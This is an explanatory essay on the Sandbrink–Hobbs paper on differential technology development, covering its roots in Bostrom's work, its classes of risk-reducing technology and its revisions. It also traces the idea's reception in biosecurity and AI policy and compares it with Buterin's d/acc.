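# The Sandbrink–Hobbs paper on differential technology development: origins and reception

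## What did Sandbrink, Hobbs and their co-authors add to Bostrom's principle?

Differential technology development is an approach to innovation policy that tries to reduce the dangers of new technology by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Governments and funders who follow it speed up technologies that protect people from a danger and slow down those that create it, so that the protection is ready first. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, summarized the idea in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research* as holding off on the ability to create pandemics until the world can contain them.

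The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the principle in 2002. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues reworked it for governments, research funders and companies. The paper's five authors are, in order, Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg. According to their Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the paper, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Hobbs contributed mostly while he was a Research Scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom also worked at the institute, an Oxford University research centre.

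### Bostrom's argument from leaky bans

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom surveyed the ways humanity could go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential, and offered the principle as one of several recommendations at the end. His argument for it started from the limits of bans. If a technology is feasible and promises large profits, somebody will probably develop it, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. Bans are weakest against technologies that need no rare materials or large factories, because inspectors then have little to look for.

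An imperfectly enforced ban can still be good enough, and Bostrom thought this might be true of a ban on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. His opposite example was a microscopic robot that copies itself in the natural environment. A single breach of that ban could kill everyone, so it would have to be perfect, which he thought exceedingly difficult to achieve.

That left people able to influence only the speed of development, and perhaps its order. Bostrom called his policy "differential technological development". It meant trying to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biotechnology, he wanted more research into vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and he wanted to delay biological weapons as long as possible. In nanotechnology, which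 builds devices at the scale of molecules, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack. He considered work that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral, unless it was done by countries "we identify as responsible", because he saw their lead over potential enemies as a gain. He also wanted superintelligence developed early because it could help against other dangers.

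In the paper that introduced his principle, Bostrom proposed influencing the timing of new technologies. He also defended pre-emptive force, as a last resort, against a state that refused to regulate advanced nanotechnology before reliable countermeasures existed. Sandbrink and his co-authors later proposed much milder tools: research budgets, regulation, philanthropy and corporate responsibility.

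In 2009 Bostrom generalized his doubts about bans into what he called the technology completion conjecture. It holds that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg illustrated the conjecture in *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter that draws partly on the joint paper. His examples were Leonardo da Vinci's airscrew, which became the helicopter some centuries later, and the calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed in the 1820s, which others had mostly built by 1991. The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flight or gene editing. Sandberg did not take it to mean that every possible machine will exist, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, and time and matter are finite.

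If the conjecture is right, delay can only postpone a dangerous capability, which is worthwhile if people use the time to prepare. Suppose that a dangerous technology would arrive in year 20 and the defence against it in year 30. People would live with the danger and without the defence for ten years, which Bostrom called a "period of vulnerability". Delaying the dangerous technology or bringing the defence forward by ten years would close that gap. A general slowdown that delayed both by ten years would leave the gap unchanged, so it is a different policy from differential technology development.

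Sandberg gave two alternative histories, with the same inventions as the real one, to show how much their order can matter. If vaccines or antibiotics had come before long sea voyages, they would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed Europeans to the New World. If space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, some people might have been living off the planet by the time a nuclear war could threaten the rest. Nobody in the fifteenth century could have arranged the better order, though, and a modern government can't learn from these examples how to find it.

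### The 2014 and 2019 statements

In their forum post, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues credited the concept to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book about advanced AI, as did Sandberg in his chapter. Sandberg says Bostrom used the concept in the book to explore how the risks would change depending on whether advanced AI arrived before or after other technologies. The term is older than the book. The scientist Michael Nielsen traces it to the 2002 paper in a set of notes (Nielsen, 2024) and adds that the concept has earlier roots. Sandberg suggested the followers of the philosopher Mo Zi as one very early case. In China's Warring States period, they spread knowledge of defensive warfare among cities under attack to make aggression impractical.

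*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which asks whether there is some level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation by default, restates the principle. This version is close to the first, with a few changes of wording. It calls for slowing the "development" of dangerous technologies rather than their "implementation", so the intervention comes earlier. It also gives priority to slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that lower it, whether the risk comes from other technologies or from nature.

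### Sorting technologies by their effect on one another

Sandbrink and his co-authors kept Bostrom's idea of slowing some technologies and speeding up others, but changed the basis for choosing them. In their definition, the aim is to "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". Bostrom had divided technologies into dangerous and beneficial ones, with a preference for beneficial ones that offset other hazards. In the 2022 version, offsetting hazards is the sole aim. Bostrom's wording covers a better painkiller because it is beneficial, but the newer version covers it only if it lowers the risk from something else.

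The authors presented this as a gap in responsible innovation, an academic and policy tradition that aims to steer research and technology towards socially acceptable ends. They argued that work in that tradition had mostly tried to shape technologies one at a time, and they wanted funders and regulators to look at a whole portfolio instead. Besides asking whether each project is safe and useful, funders and regulators would ask what else has to exist before it succeeds, and whether anyone is paying for that.

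To make the comparison possible they defined four classes. The definitions below follow Sandbrink and colleagues, and the examples come from Sandberg.

| Class | What places a technology in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing technology | It harms society gradually or could cause a catastrophe | Research that makes a dangerous pathogen spread more easily |
| Safety technology | It reduces harm by modifying the risky technology itself | Coded locks on nuclear weapons |
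| Defensive technology | It reduces the risk from another technology and leaves that technology as it is | Seat belts and airbags |
| Substitute technology | It gives similar benefits to a risky technology at less risk | Replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals |

Electricity provides examples of all four. A coal-fired power station is a risk-increasing technology of the gradual kind, because its emissions add to climate change year after year. Equipment that captures the station's carbon dioxide is a safety technology. A sea wall is a defensive technology, because it limits the damage from rising water without changing the power station. Solar panels are a substitute, because they supply electricity without burning coal.

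Comparing the options this way shows differences that a review of any one of them would miss. The sea wall protects one stretch of coast against one kind of harm, and may cause other problems. A contributor to the Summer of Protocols forum, discussing the paper in *Thinking Out Loud*, pointed out that flood barriers can increase erosion on neighbouring land. Carbon capture addresses the coal plant's emissions, but the owner has to install it. Solar power doesn't need the owner's cooperation, and may draw customers away from the plant.

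Safety technologies are hard to separate consistently from defensive ones. Sandberg counted crumple zones as defensive because they leave the basic technology of the car alone, but he counted carbon capture as a safety technology, although a capture unit is also an addition to a plant that burns coal as before. A machine that removed the same carbon dioxide from the open air would be defensive by the paper's definition. The distinction still helps to establish whose consent a policy needs. People who develop a defence can often deploy it themselves, while those who develop a safety technology depend on whoever runs the risky one, who may not cooperate. Sandberg noted that the military resented the coded locks and took many years to fit them properly, and that someone may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

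Substitutes were the most distinctive of the four. Bostrom's 2002 examples for biotechnology and nanotechnology were defences, which assume that the dangerous technology will exist. A substitute may remove the reason for building it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who appeared with Sandbrink on Hear This Idea, described the same approach, saying that a researcher sometimes has to invent the safer version before someone else solves the same problem with an extremely dangerous one. Sandberg's example was a proposed vaccine carried by a live virus that spreads among wild animals. Delivering the vaccine without a virus would protect the animals with less risk.

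### How order changes outcomes

Timing matters for substitutes because an early technology gains advantages that have little to do with its quality. Sandberg listed several: it attracts the first investment, shapes public attitudes, and may set the standard that later products have to meet. Its users also attract more users, and regulators write their rules around it. A safer alternative that arrives ten years later has to overcome these advantages, even if most people would have chosen it at the start.

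Other effects of order are more direct. Some technologies cannot exist without earlier ones. A telescope needs clear glass, and a telegraph needs electricity. People can sometimes see such a dependence long in advance, as Emanuel Swedenborg did in 1714 when he observed that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need an engine with enough force for its weight. A technology can also change what an existing one does, as radio did when it made the telephone mobile. A government can therefore support a defence directly or support a component on which several defences depend.

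The same reasoning applies to the safety of a single product. Sandberg cited a rule of thumb among security engineers that security should be part of the original design, because protections added late are often useless. He called this differential development on a very small scale.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and their co-authors used low-emission energy as their real, full-scale example. In every version of their abstract, they cite it as the precedent and ask whether governments could do something similar about engineered pathogens or AI. Sandberg explains in his chapter that research was expensive at first and the electricity could not compete on price. Continued support worked because the price of a solar module falls by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubles, and cheaper modules sell faster, so the next doubling comes sooner.

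The solar power precedent fits the theory less neatly than the abstracts suggest. Sandberg acknowledged that early supporters of solar power worried largely about fossil fuels running out, and that pollution and climate change became strong motives only later. So in the best example of the approach, people were partly doing the right thing for another reason. The harm from burning coal also built up over decades, which left time to develop the alternative. A pathogen that spreads around the world in weeks would leave no such time, so the defence would have to exist beforehand.

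### Two conditions for using it

The authors set two conditions for the approach. People must be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects, and they must be able to change when it arrives relative to other technologies. The authors judged both "sometimes viable" and kept that judgment through every revision.

The word "identify" makes the first condition much easier to meet, because policymakers who did not foresee a danger can still act once they see it. Sandbrink and colleagues maintained that the approach can help even late in the spread of some harmful technologies. Coal is again the obvious example. If a technology could cause a sudden catastrophe, however, it may be too late to act once the harm is visible, so policymakers would need to foresee it. Sandberg thought foresight was easiest when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, when improvement comes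 in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly.

The second condition raises the difficulty Bostrom started with. In the revised paper, as quoted by *Thinking Out Loud*, the authors conceded that delay may be hard unless one actor, or a few who coordinate, lead the field. They thought international organisations might be the best means of influence where a technology affects the balance of world power. Such organisations have little influence in the world Bostrom described, where there are many independent powers.

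Speeding up a defence requires less agreement, and Sandberg emphasised it most. A ban fails if one developer out of fifty ignores it, but a vaccine programme can succeed if one funder out of fifty believes in it. He also expected less political resistance, since researchers fight threats to their funding and welcome new money. This is a good argument for speeding up defences, but it does little to support slowing down risky technologies, which is the only option when no defence or substitute is in sight.

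### From a principle to one lens among several

The paper had three titles in under two years, and the authors moderated their claim along the way. The first version, posted in October 2022, had the subtitle "A responsible innovation principle for navigating technology risks". In the forum post, Sandbrink and colleagues listed "responsible innovation sequencing" and "differential progress" as the leading alternatives to "differential technology development". They said they chose the last because it would fit best into the literature on responsible innovation.

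"Differential progress" is a wider idea than differential technology development, since it also covers advances in institutions, methods and other things besides technology. The paper limited itself to technology, but its authors saw merit in extending their proposal to differential progress, or in defining technology broadly enough to include the design of institutions. Bostrom had allowed for this in 2002, when he named peace, international cooperation and democratic traditions as developments outside technology that help in almost every scenario.

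In the 2022 abstract of *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink and colleagues proposed a principle that "calls for" action on the relative timing of technologies. They claimed it was particularly promising against "potential catastrophic risks" from synthetic biology and AI. By the revision of December 2023, the subtitle had become "An innovation governance consideration for navigating technology risks", and the abstract described an approach that "involves considering opportunities" to affect timing. They added that it does not replace broader governance of innovation, and called it "one lens which may help generate governance options". Those options would then go through a fuller assessment.

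The difference between a principle and a lens matters a great deal to anyone who has to use the paper. A research council that accepts the principle has a reason to move money from a risky project to a protective one. With only a lens, the council can draw up a list but must still weigh each item against cost, fairness, lost benefits and whatever else it cares about. The lens is the weaker version, which makes it easier to defend, and it is also harder to get wrong because it gives the council less guidance.

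In smaller changes, the authors removed the sentence about harmful technologies that have already spread widely and shortened "potential catastrophic risks" to "potential risks". But they made one suggestion bolder. In 2022 they had suggested that it may be beneficial to "delay" risk-increasing technologies, and in 2023 they wrote "delay or halt". Suggesting a halt is hard to reconcile with the technology completion conjecture, which implies that a halt lasts only as long as everyone keeps to it.

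The final version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), appeared under this new title in the peer-reviewed journal *Science and Public Policy* on 30 July 2024. It describes an approach that uses interactions between technologies "to reduce specific risks across a technology portfolio". It keeps the four classes, the two conditions and the phrase "delay or halt". The abstract still omits the word "principle" and no longer includes the sentence about one lens, but it keeps the modest phrasing that "consideration of" the approach may inform funding and regulation.

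The article's keywords still include Bostrom's older name for the idea, "differential technological development". Anyone tracing the paper's influence therefore has to search for three titles and two names for the idea, and separate the people who used this paper from those who took the idea directly from Bostrom.

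## Who has used the idea in biosecurity and AI safety policy?

The documented users of the Sandbrink–Hobbs paper are a course provider, three of its students and the writer of a blog post on defensive technology. Other writers use the term but credit Bostrom or AI safety researchers in general. A larger number of policy proposals only resemble the idea, by putting protective technologies first. This resemblance is weak evidence of influence, since a health agency can want earlier warning of outbreaks without a theory about the order in which technologies should be developed.

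### Vaccine platforms as a case of substitution

The best worked example in biosecurity is older than the paper. In *Biosecurity risks associated with vaccine platform technologies*, Sandbrink and the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz compared ways of making vaccines by how far research on each could help someone engineer a pathogen. The journal *Vaccine* published the article in April 2022, six months before the preprint, so it is background to the idea rather than a use of the paper.

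A vaccine platform is a delivery method that developers can reuse for different diseases. In a virally vectored vaccine, a modified virus carries genetic instructions into the body's cells, which make a harmless piece of the pathogen for the immune system to recognise. An RNA vaccine delivers the instructions as RNA, without a virus. Both can make a vaccine against a new disease available sooner, so a funder can treat them as alternative ways to get the same benefit.

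Sandbrink and Koblentz judged that work on viral vectors had relatively high potential for misuse, and that RNA vaccines had relatively little. Some people are already immune to the virus that carries a viral-vector vaccine, which can make the vaccine less effective. Developers therefore look for ways around that immunity, and someone could apply their findings to a dangerous virus. The work may also enable more people to engineer viruses of particular concern, such as close relatives of smallpox.

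On Hear This Idea, Sandbrink gave a historical reason to worry about such transfers. The Soviet biological weapons programme tested genetic modifications on a harmless relative of the smallpox virus, intending to transfer them to smallpox itself.

The article suggested prioritizing investment in promising RNA vaccines, which is substitution as the later paper uses the term. It also suggested making viral vectors less risky by using viruses that don't cause disease in humans and by getting around existing immunity without genetic changes. These two measures are closer to safety technologies.

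The safer option was unusually easy to choose in this case because RNA vaccines had just been shown to work against COVID-19. If the safer option were slower or less effective, a funder would have to weigh lives lost to disease against a risk of misuse that nobody can measure well. Replacing viral vectors in vaccines would also leave much of the problem in place. Sandbrink and Koblentz noted that gene therapy researchers do more work on viral vectors than vaccine researchers do.

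### Sandbrink's thesis and the case for delay

Sandbrink later designed a funding rule for such choices in his 2023 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Panoptic dual-use management*. He argued that oversight of dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, concentrates on individual projects. This works for the most dangerous experiments but fails when the risk comes from many projects that each add a little to what a malicious person could do.

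Sandbrink modeled his proposal on the reduction of carbon emissions. A laboratory that makes pathogen engineering easier imposes a risk on everyone else without compensating them, which economists call a negative externality. He sketched a system of tiered risk scores for research on viruses, which funders could use as a tiebreaker between projects that were close to being funded. If two gene therapy proposals were competing for the last grant, the one with the lower risk score would get it, and researchers would have a reason to propose safer methods next time.

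A funder gives up very little scientific merit by using a tiebreaker, so the measure is easy to adopt, but it doesn't affect a risky proposal that ranks well above the cut-off. Sandbrink wanted several overlapping measures, run by different institutions in different countries. Sandbrink's approach is related to differential technology development, but the thesis abstract doesn't use that term, and the approach works through incentives, with any change in timing as a by-product.

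One of the thesis's case studies was the search for unknown viruses in wildlife. Esvelt's rough estimate of its risks and benefits in the podcast is the most explicit argument for delay in this literature. There are probably hundreds of viruses in nature that could cause a pandemic, so he gave any one of them about a 1 in 100 chance of infecting people and spreading this century. Identifying one would therefore prevent at most a hundredth of a pandemic on average. But to persuade anyone to act, the discoverers would have to publish the genome, and tens of thousands of people have the skills to build a virus from one. Esvelt supposed a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody would do it. Over a century, that would cause about one deliberate pandemic on average, a hundred times the number prevented.

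The 1 per cent is a guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If the annual chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would equal the expected gain. But Esvelt also assumed that identification would be certain to prevent the natural pandemic, which favours the case for identification.

### The paper in the classroom

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and pandemics, assigned the 2022 paper in its course *Biosecurity Fundamentals: Pandemics*. Before class, participants had to consider how they might apply the paper's framing to risks from AI and biotechnology. The course reached people who were preparing to work in the field. BlueDot's later biosecurity course opens with the unit *Building a Pandemic-Proof World* and moves from prevention and detection to blocking transmission and rapid vaccines. Its public outline doesn't list readings, so it's unclear whether BlueDot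 still assigns the paper.

At least one group of students cited the 2022 preprint for the view that carefully guided technology could make the world more secure. Chen, Holub and Tice cited it alongside Buterin and others in *Enhancing biosecurity with AI agents*, one of the top submissions to BlueDot's October 2023 pandemics course. They asked how language models could speed up protective work without giving the same help to attackers.

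The students interviewed nine biosecurity professionals, five of them from non-profit organisations. Seven already used language models at work. The students estimated that models could do much of the work in about half the tasks their interviewees described, such as reading reports, reviewing safety forms and writing summaries. They proposed five tools, including a virtual laboratory safety officer and one that would check research proposals for potential misuse. They also compiled more than 75 public datasets for people who wanted to build such tools.

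Far more people work on biosecurity than on bioterrorism, so the proposal assumes that an assistant for routine professional tasks should help the defenders more. Chen and colleagues did not recommend speeding up AI in general, and their interviewees leaned towards thinking that AI would raise biological risk overall. Nine interviews are enough to identify possible tools, but not to establish which side would gain more from them.

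The blog post *Beyond Defensive Technology* also cites the paper, though its writer attributes the original idea to Bostrom and names only two of the paper's five authors, Sandberg and Dafoe. The writer applies the category of substitutes to weapons, with the taser as a replacement for the gun. The writer also argues that defences protect whatever already exists, good or bad. Training an AI model to resist manipulation keeps criminals from misusing it, but it would also keep a dictator's subjects from disabling the model that watches them.

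*Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, by another writer, recommends "differential technology development" by name and describes it as an idea to borrow from AI safety. Sandbrink himself works on biosecurity, but the term seems to have lost its association with that field by the time this writer encountered it.

### Biosecurity policies that resemble the idea

Policy organisations have produced detailed plans for getting biological defences ready first. One of the fullest is *Reinforcing biosecurity*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. It urges the European Union to invest in three layers of protection: early detection, rapid production of vaccines and treatments, and equipment that slows transmission in the meantime.

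For detection, CFG recommended metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can find a pathogen that nobody was looking for. It cited an estimate by the research organisation RAND that five days' extra warning of COVID-19 would have cut deaths from 149 to 134 per 100,000 people, or by roughly 70,000 across the EU's population of 450 million. Sequencing waste water at ten sites would cost about €10 million a year. In simulations of such a system, the typical outbreak had infected about 0.3 per cent of people before anyone detected it.

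The vaccine target is 100 days from detection. CFG cited a modelling estimate that meeting it in the last pandemic would have prevented a further 8.33 million deaths. The target would not be enough alone. Esvelt gave the example on Hear This Idea of the Omicron variant, which infected more than a quarter of Americans within 100 days of first being sequenced. CFG's third layer addresses this gap with reusable respirators, disinfectant vapours and far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that inactivates germs in the air. CFG put the cost of respirators for 50 million essential workers at €2 billion.

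This is close to what Sandbrink, Hobbs and their co-authors proposed for defensive technology, but the CFG report doesn't cite their paper in notes 10 to 145. Those notes cite Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) several times. CFG's layers cover detection and defence, but not delay.

Two other organisations made proposals that resemble the idea. One, the Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, called for federal screening of all orders for synthetic DNA and for better early warning of pathogens. It argued that the possibility of a laboratory release during COVID-19 had revealed serious weaknesses, whatever the origin of the virus. When suppliers screen orders, they check what a customer has asked for before making it, which restricts dangerous uses of DNA synthesis while leaving the technology available. The United States has only part of such a system. In another report,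 the Belfer Center found that screening was not mandatory across the whole private market and that outbreak detection was still too reactive.

The second organisation is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which has put up to $3.1 billion into vaccine research, development and manufacturing. In its *Biosecurity Strategy* (2024), CEPI accepted responsibility for making sure its investments don't cause an epidemic through accident or misuse. CEPI could act on Sandbrink and Koblentz's comparison because it chooses among vaccine platforms. Its stated reasons for the strategy were the attention to laboratory safety after COVID-19 and rapid advances in biotechnology and AI, which would have concerned a vaccine funder even without the idea of differential technology development.

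### Adapting society to advanced AI

In AI policy, the closest idea to defensive technology is "societal adaptation". In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) defined it as reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. They contrasted it with changing the capabilities themselves, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by limiting who may use it.

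They divided the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation starts at the third step. If criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords, a company can help avoid the attack by making its staff's contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and flagging suspicious messages. It can also limit the damage after a break-in, for example by having planted misleading documents among the real ones.

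The argument for adaptation was based on the falling cost of building AI systems. Training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to build a given system, controlling all of them becomes impractical and, in the view of Bernardi and colleagues, undesirable. Bostrom had made the same point about bans in 2002. Unlike Bostrom, Bernardi and colleagues did not combine adaptation with slowing anything down, although they insisted that controls on capabilities remain crucial.

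Both papers use climate policy as a model. Sandbrink and his co-authors took low-emission energy as their precedent, which reduces the cause of climate change, while Bernardi and colleagues compared their proposal to adapting to the warming that happens anyway. The Bernardi paper cites Buterin's 2023 essay, a work by Dafoe and an article that Sandbrink co-wrote on another subject. It does not cite the 2022 paper, so it belongs with the proposals that only resemble that paper's idea.

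Bernardi and colleagues wanted governments, companies and independent organisations to keep identifying risks, choosing adaptations and measuring whether the adaptations work. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) draws on their paper and starts on the measurement by setting out how to assess a society's ability to cope with shocks from AI. Practice is further behind, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". The available measures it lists include DNA synthesis screening, plans for responding to cyberattacks and media literacy programmes.

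### Giving cyber defenders access first

Cybersecurity has the most detailed plan for controlling who gets a technology first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed "differential access", in which AI developers shape access to systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders have an advantage over attackers. For example, a company with a model that finds complex software flaws would first give it to vetted security researchers and to programmers who maintain widely used free software, so that they could repair flaws before the general release.

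A developer would promote low-risk tools widely, manage access to riskier ones, and limit the most powerful to a few defenders, chosen by how securely they can use the system and how much other people depend on them. The researchers described four possible schemes. In the most open, start-ups and established suppliers would get early access and financial incentives to build protection for critical infrastructure. In the most restrictive, the model's owner, perhaps a government, would keep it private and carry out simulated attacks for organisations that want to test their defences.

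The 2022 paper's classes don't fit this case well. The same model can find a flaw for someone who wants to repair it and for someone who wants to exploit it, so there is no separate defensive technology to bring forward. Developers would instead choose who gets the same technology first. The defenders' head start lasts only until attackers steal the model, build their own or find a comparable one that anybody can download. Small businesses might have to wait along with the attackers, and would depend on their suppliers to pass on the benefit.

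The UK AI Security Institute supported the study, but that does not mean it adopted any of the schemes. The researchers pointed to the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, as an example of government funding for the tools themselves. According to Chen and colleagues, the White House and major AI companies launched this two-year competition in 2023 to improve the security of software in critical infrastructure, and the students wanted something similar for biosecurity. The competition resembles differential technology development because it uses public money to speed up a defence. The bibliography of *Asymmetry by Design* includes a paper on privacy that Dafoe co-wrote, but neither the 2022 paper nor anything by Bostrom.

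### Hobbs's later work

Hobbs moved into jobs where the idea could have been useful. Longview's profile describes him as a policy adviser placed with the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit. He led a project there on how the OECD could help governments manage long-term, extreme risks. According to the OECD's profile, his subjects included AI, biotechnology and "anticipatory innovation". GovAI's profile lists him as Director of AI Policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

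None of the three profiles mentions differential technology development or names a publication in which he used it, so they document no link between the paper and his later policy work. Short professional biographies rarely describe a person's ideas, so the omission is not evidence that he stopped using this one.

### Downloads and citations

An archived copy of the preprint's page from June 2026 listed 1,365 downloads and 9,896 abstract views. People found the paper, but download counts can't establish whether anybody read it, agreed with it or changed a decision because of it.

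The preprint's download total also would not include BlueDot's students, who were sent to the copy in Oxford University's repository. Readers could also get the final article by Sandbrink and colleagues for free.

Citation counts have similar gaps. The article's citation field on EconPapers, an economics index, was blank in April 2025, eight months after publication. An economics index could easily miss citations in biosecurity or AI policy, and citations of the preprint, such as Chen and colleagues', would not count toward the article's total. The title changes scatter the references further, and Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography still lists the work under its 2022 subtitle.

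## How does Buterin's d/acc differ from the paper's proposal?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made prominent use of the 2022 paper in a blog post, *My techno-optimism* (2023), which a citation index would probably miss. He was responding to a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shared much of that enthusiasm, but he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed. He wrote that some technologies can reduce the harm that others do, and that the pursuit of profit won't automatically produce the right ones.

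Buterin named his alternative d/acc. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential. The name echoes e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement whose supporters want technology to progress as fast as possible.

Buterin traced the core idea of d/acc to the effective altruism movement, where it is known as differential technology development. He called the Oxford researchers' 2022 paper a "good exposition" of the principle and reproduced its figure showing how the approach can reduce harm. He also told effective altruists that d/acc was a "re-branding" of the idea, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He clearly knew the paper, but this doesn't show that he got the idea from it. He credited the wider literature, and he doesn't use the paper's four classes of technology in his own argument.

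### Why Buterin links defence to freedom

Sandbrink, Hobbs and their co-authors wanted protective technologies because they reduce risk. Buterin wanted them also because he thought people can govern themselves more freely when defence is easy. His main example was Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power and referendums settle major decisions. He attributed the country's survival partly to good political strategy and partly to its mountains. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) expected that where defence is hard, there would be a period of war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

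The geographical evidence is weak, since Afghanistan's mountains have also helped to defeat invaders without producing a liberal government. Buterin's argument is more convincing when he applies it to particular policies, because a good defence can replace a restriction. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers if computers are more secure, and less reason to go after people who spread a disease if vaccines arrive faster.

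Buterin had also seen how badly groups handle restrictions while advising Gitcoin Grants. It pays for public projects through quadratic funding, a method that uses many people's small donations to decide how to divide a larger pool of money. Donors could signal that a project was good, but not that it was harmful, and Buterin noted that a fully neutral system of this kind would fund both sides of a war. He therefore proposed letting people pay a dollar to reduce a project's funding, but many participants hated the idea. He concluded that, without a central board to decide, communities find it much harder to respond to harmful things than to reward good ones. Slowing down a technology requires the harder kind of judgment, which helps explain why d/acc emphasises speeding up defences so strongly.

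### The four areas of defence

Buterin divided defence into four areas. In one of them, physical defence, he thought sturdy infrastructure was more underrated than missile shields, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. His example was Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion.

Buterin has put his own money into biological defence through Balvi, a fund that grew out of an accidental windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency in 2021. Balvi pays for work on airborne disease and requires its projects to be open source, so that anyone can inspect and copy them. Its work includes far-UVC light, which the Centre for Future Generations later recommended to the European Union. The two plans therefore overlap in equipment but differ on who should pay for it and control it.

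Buterin separated cyber defence from information defence by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Everybody can agree that a thief who breaks into a digital wallet is an attacker, but people disagree about what counts as misinformation. An example of cyber defence is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets people prove they hold a country's passport without revealing who they are. His example of information defence was Community Notes, a system on the social network X that displays corrections that users from across the political spectrum approve.

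Community Notes only awkwardly fits the paper's definition of a defensive technology. It is closer to a safety technology because the network's owner has to build it into the product. A new owner could also remove it.

In 2025 Buterin extended d/acc beyond technologies that help people survive to those that help them thrive, because he found that the two often depend on the same science. Cheap medical imaging, for instance, can help treat blood clots and connect brains to computers. This moves d/acc closer to Bostrom's 2002 principle, which favoured beneficial technologies in general, and further from the paper's proposal, which aims only to reduce risk.

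| | Bostrom, 2002 | Sandbrink and colleagues, from 2022 | d/acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to speed up | Beneficial technologies, especially those that offset other dangers | Safety, defensive and substitute technologies | Technologies that favour defence and spread power |
| What to slow down | Dangerous technologies | Risk-increasing technologies | Technologies that favour attack; in an emergency, AI computing worldwide |
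| Who acts | Mostly states, preferably with responsible ones in the lead | Governments, research funders, philanthropists and companies | Developers, open-source communities and donors, with governments as a fallback |
| Attitude to central power | Accepts it where a danger requires enforcement | Regards it as a practical tool, for example through international organisations | Regards it as a danger in its own right |

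### Surveillance as protection or as a trap

The sharpest disagreement among the three is between Bostrom and Buterin, over surveillance. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom listed surveillance, information technology and the enhancement of intelligence as technologies that could reduce many kinds of risk. He saw a strong initial case for developing all three technologies vigorously, and thought surveillance would make it easier to enforce necessary regulation. His case for surveillance follows from his argument that one secret laboratory can defeat a ban, since a government that wants the ban to work needs to find that laboratory.

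Buterin feared that nobody could escape such a government if it turned bad. He quoted a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", to show that even despots used to have limited reach. An emperor could not watch every village and had to rely on local officials. Modern transport made distance less of an obstacle, and Buterin expected AI to make it easier to watch everyone, because software can interpret camera footage. Robot armies would remove another check, since human soldiers can refuse orders. A totalitarian government with these tools might stay in power forever.

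Bostrom's 2002 paper included a repressive global regime among the ways humanity could lose its potential. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he illustrated the policing that might be necessary if individuals could easily cause mass destruction. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to check, and acknowledged that such a system could also have bad consequences. Buterin quoted the scenario in 2025 as an example of defence without democracy, and objected that the central authority is often the source of the risk. He mentioned the possibility that government-funded research had started the COVID-19 pandemic.

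Each position leaves unsolved the problem that the other addresses. Without some form of monitoring, d/acc could not protect against a weapon that an individual could build and no defence could stop. Bostrom's list of helpful technologies would make a government with complete surveillance harder to overthrow if it became a tyranny.

Buterin also rejected the idea that well-meaning groups should get ahead of everyone else. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argued with the blogger Scott Alexander about "Plan C", in which AI companies that care about safety widen their lead, pause just before their systems become truly dangerous, and use the time to make them safe. Buterin granted that the plan makes sense from the inside, but he thought it was equivalent to an openly nationalist race because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". His test was whether the world would be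 better if everyone behaved the same way. Bostrom's 2002 view that it is better for responsible countries to be ahead would fail this test.

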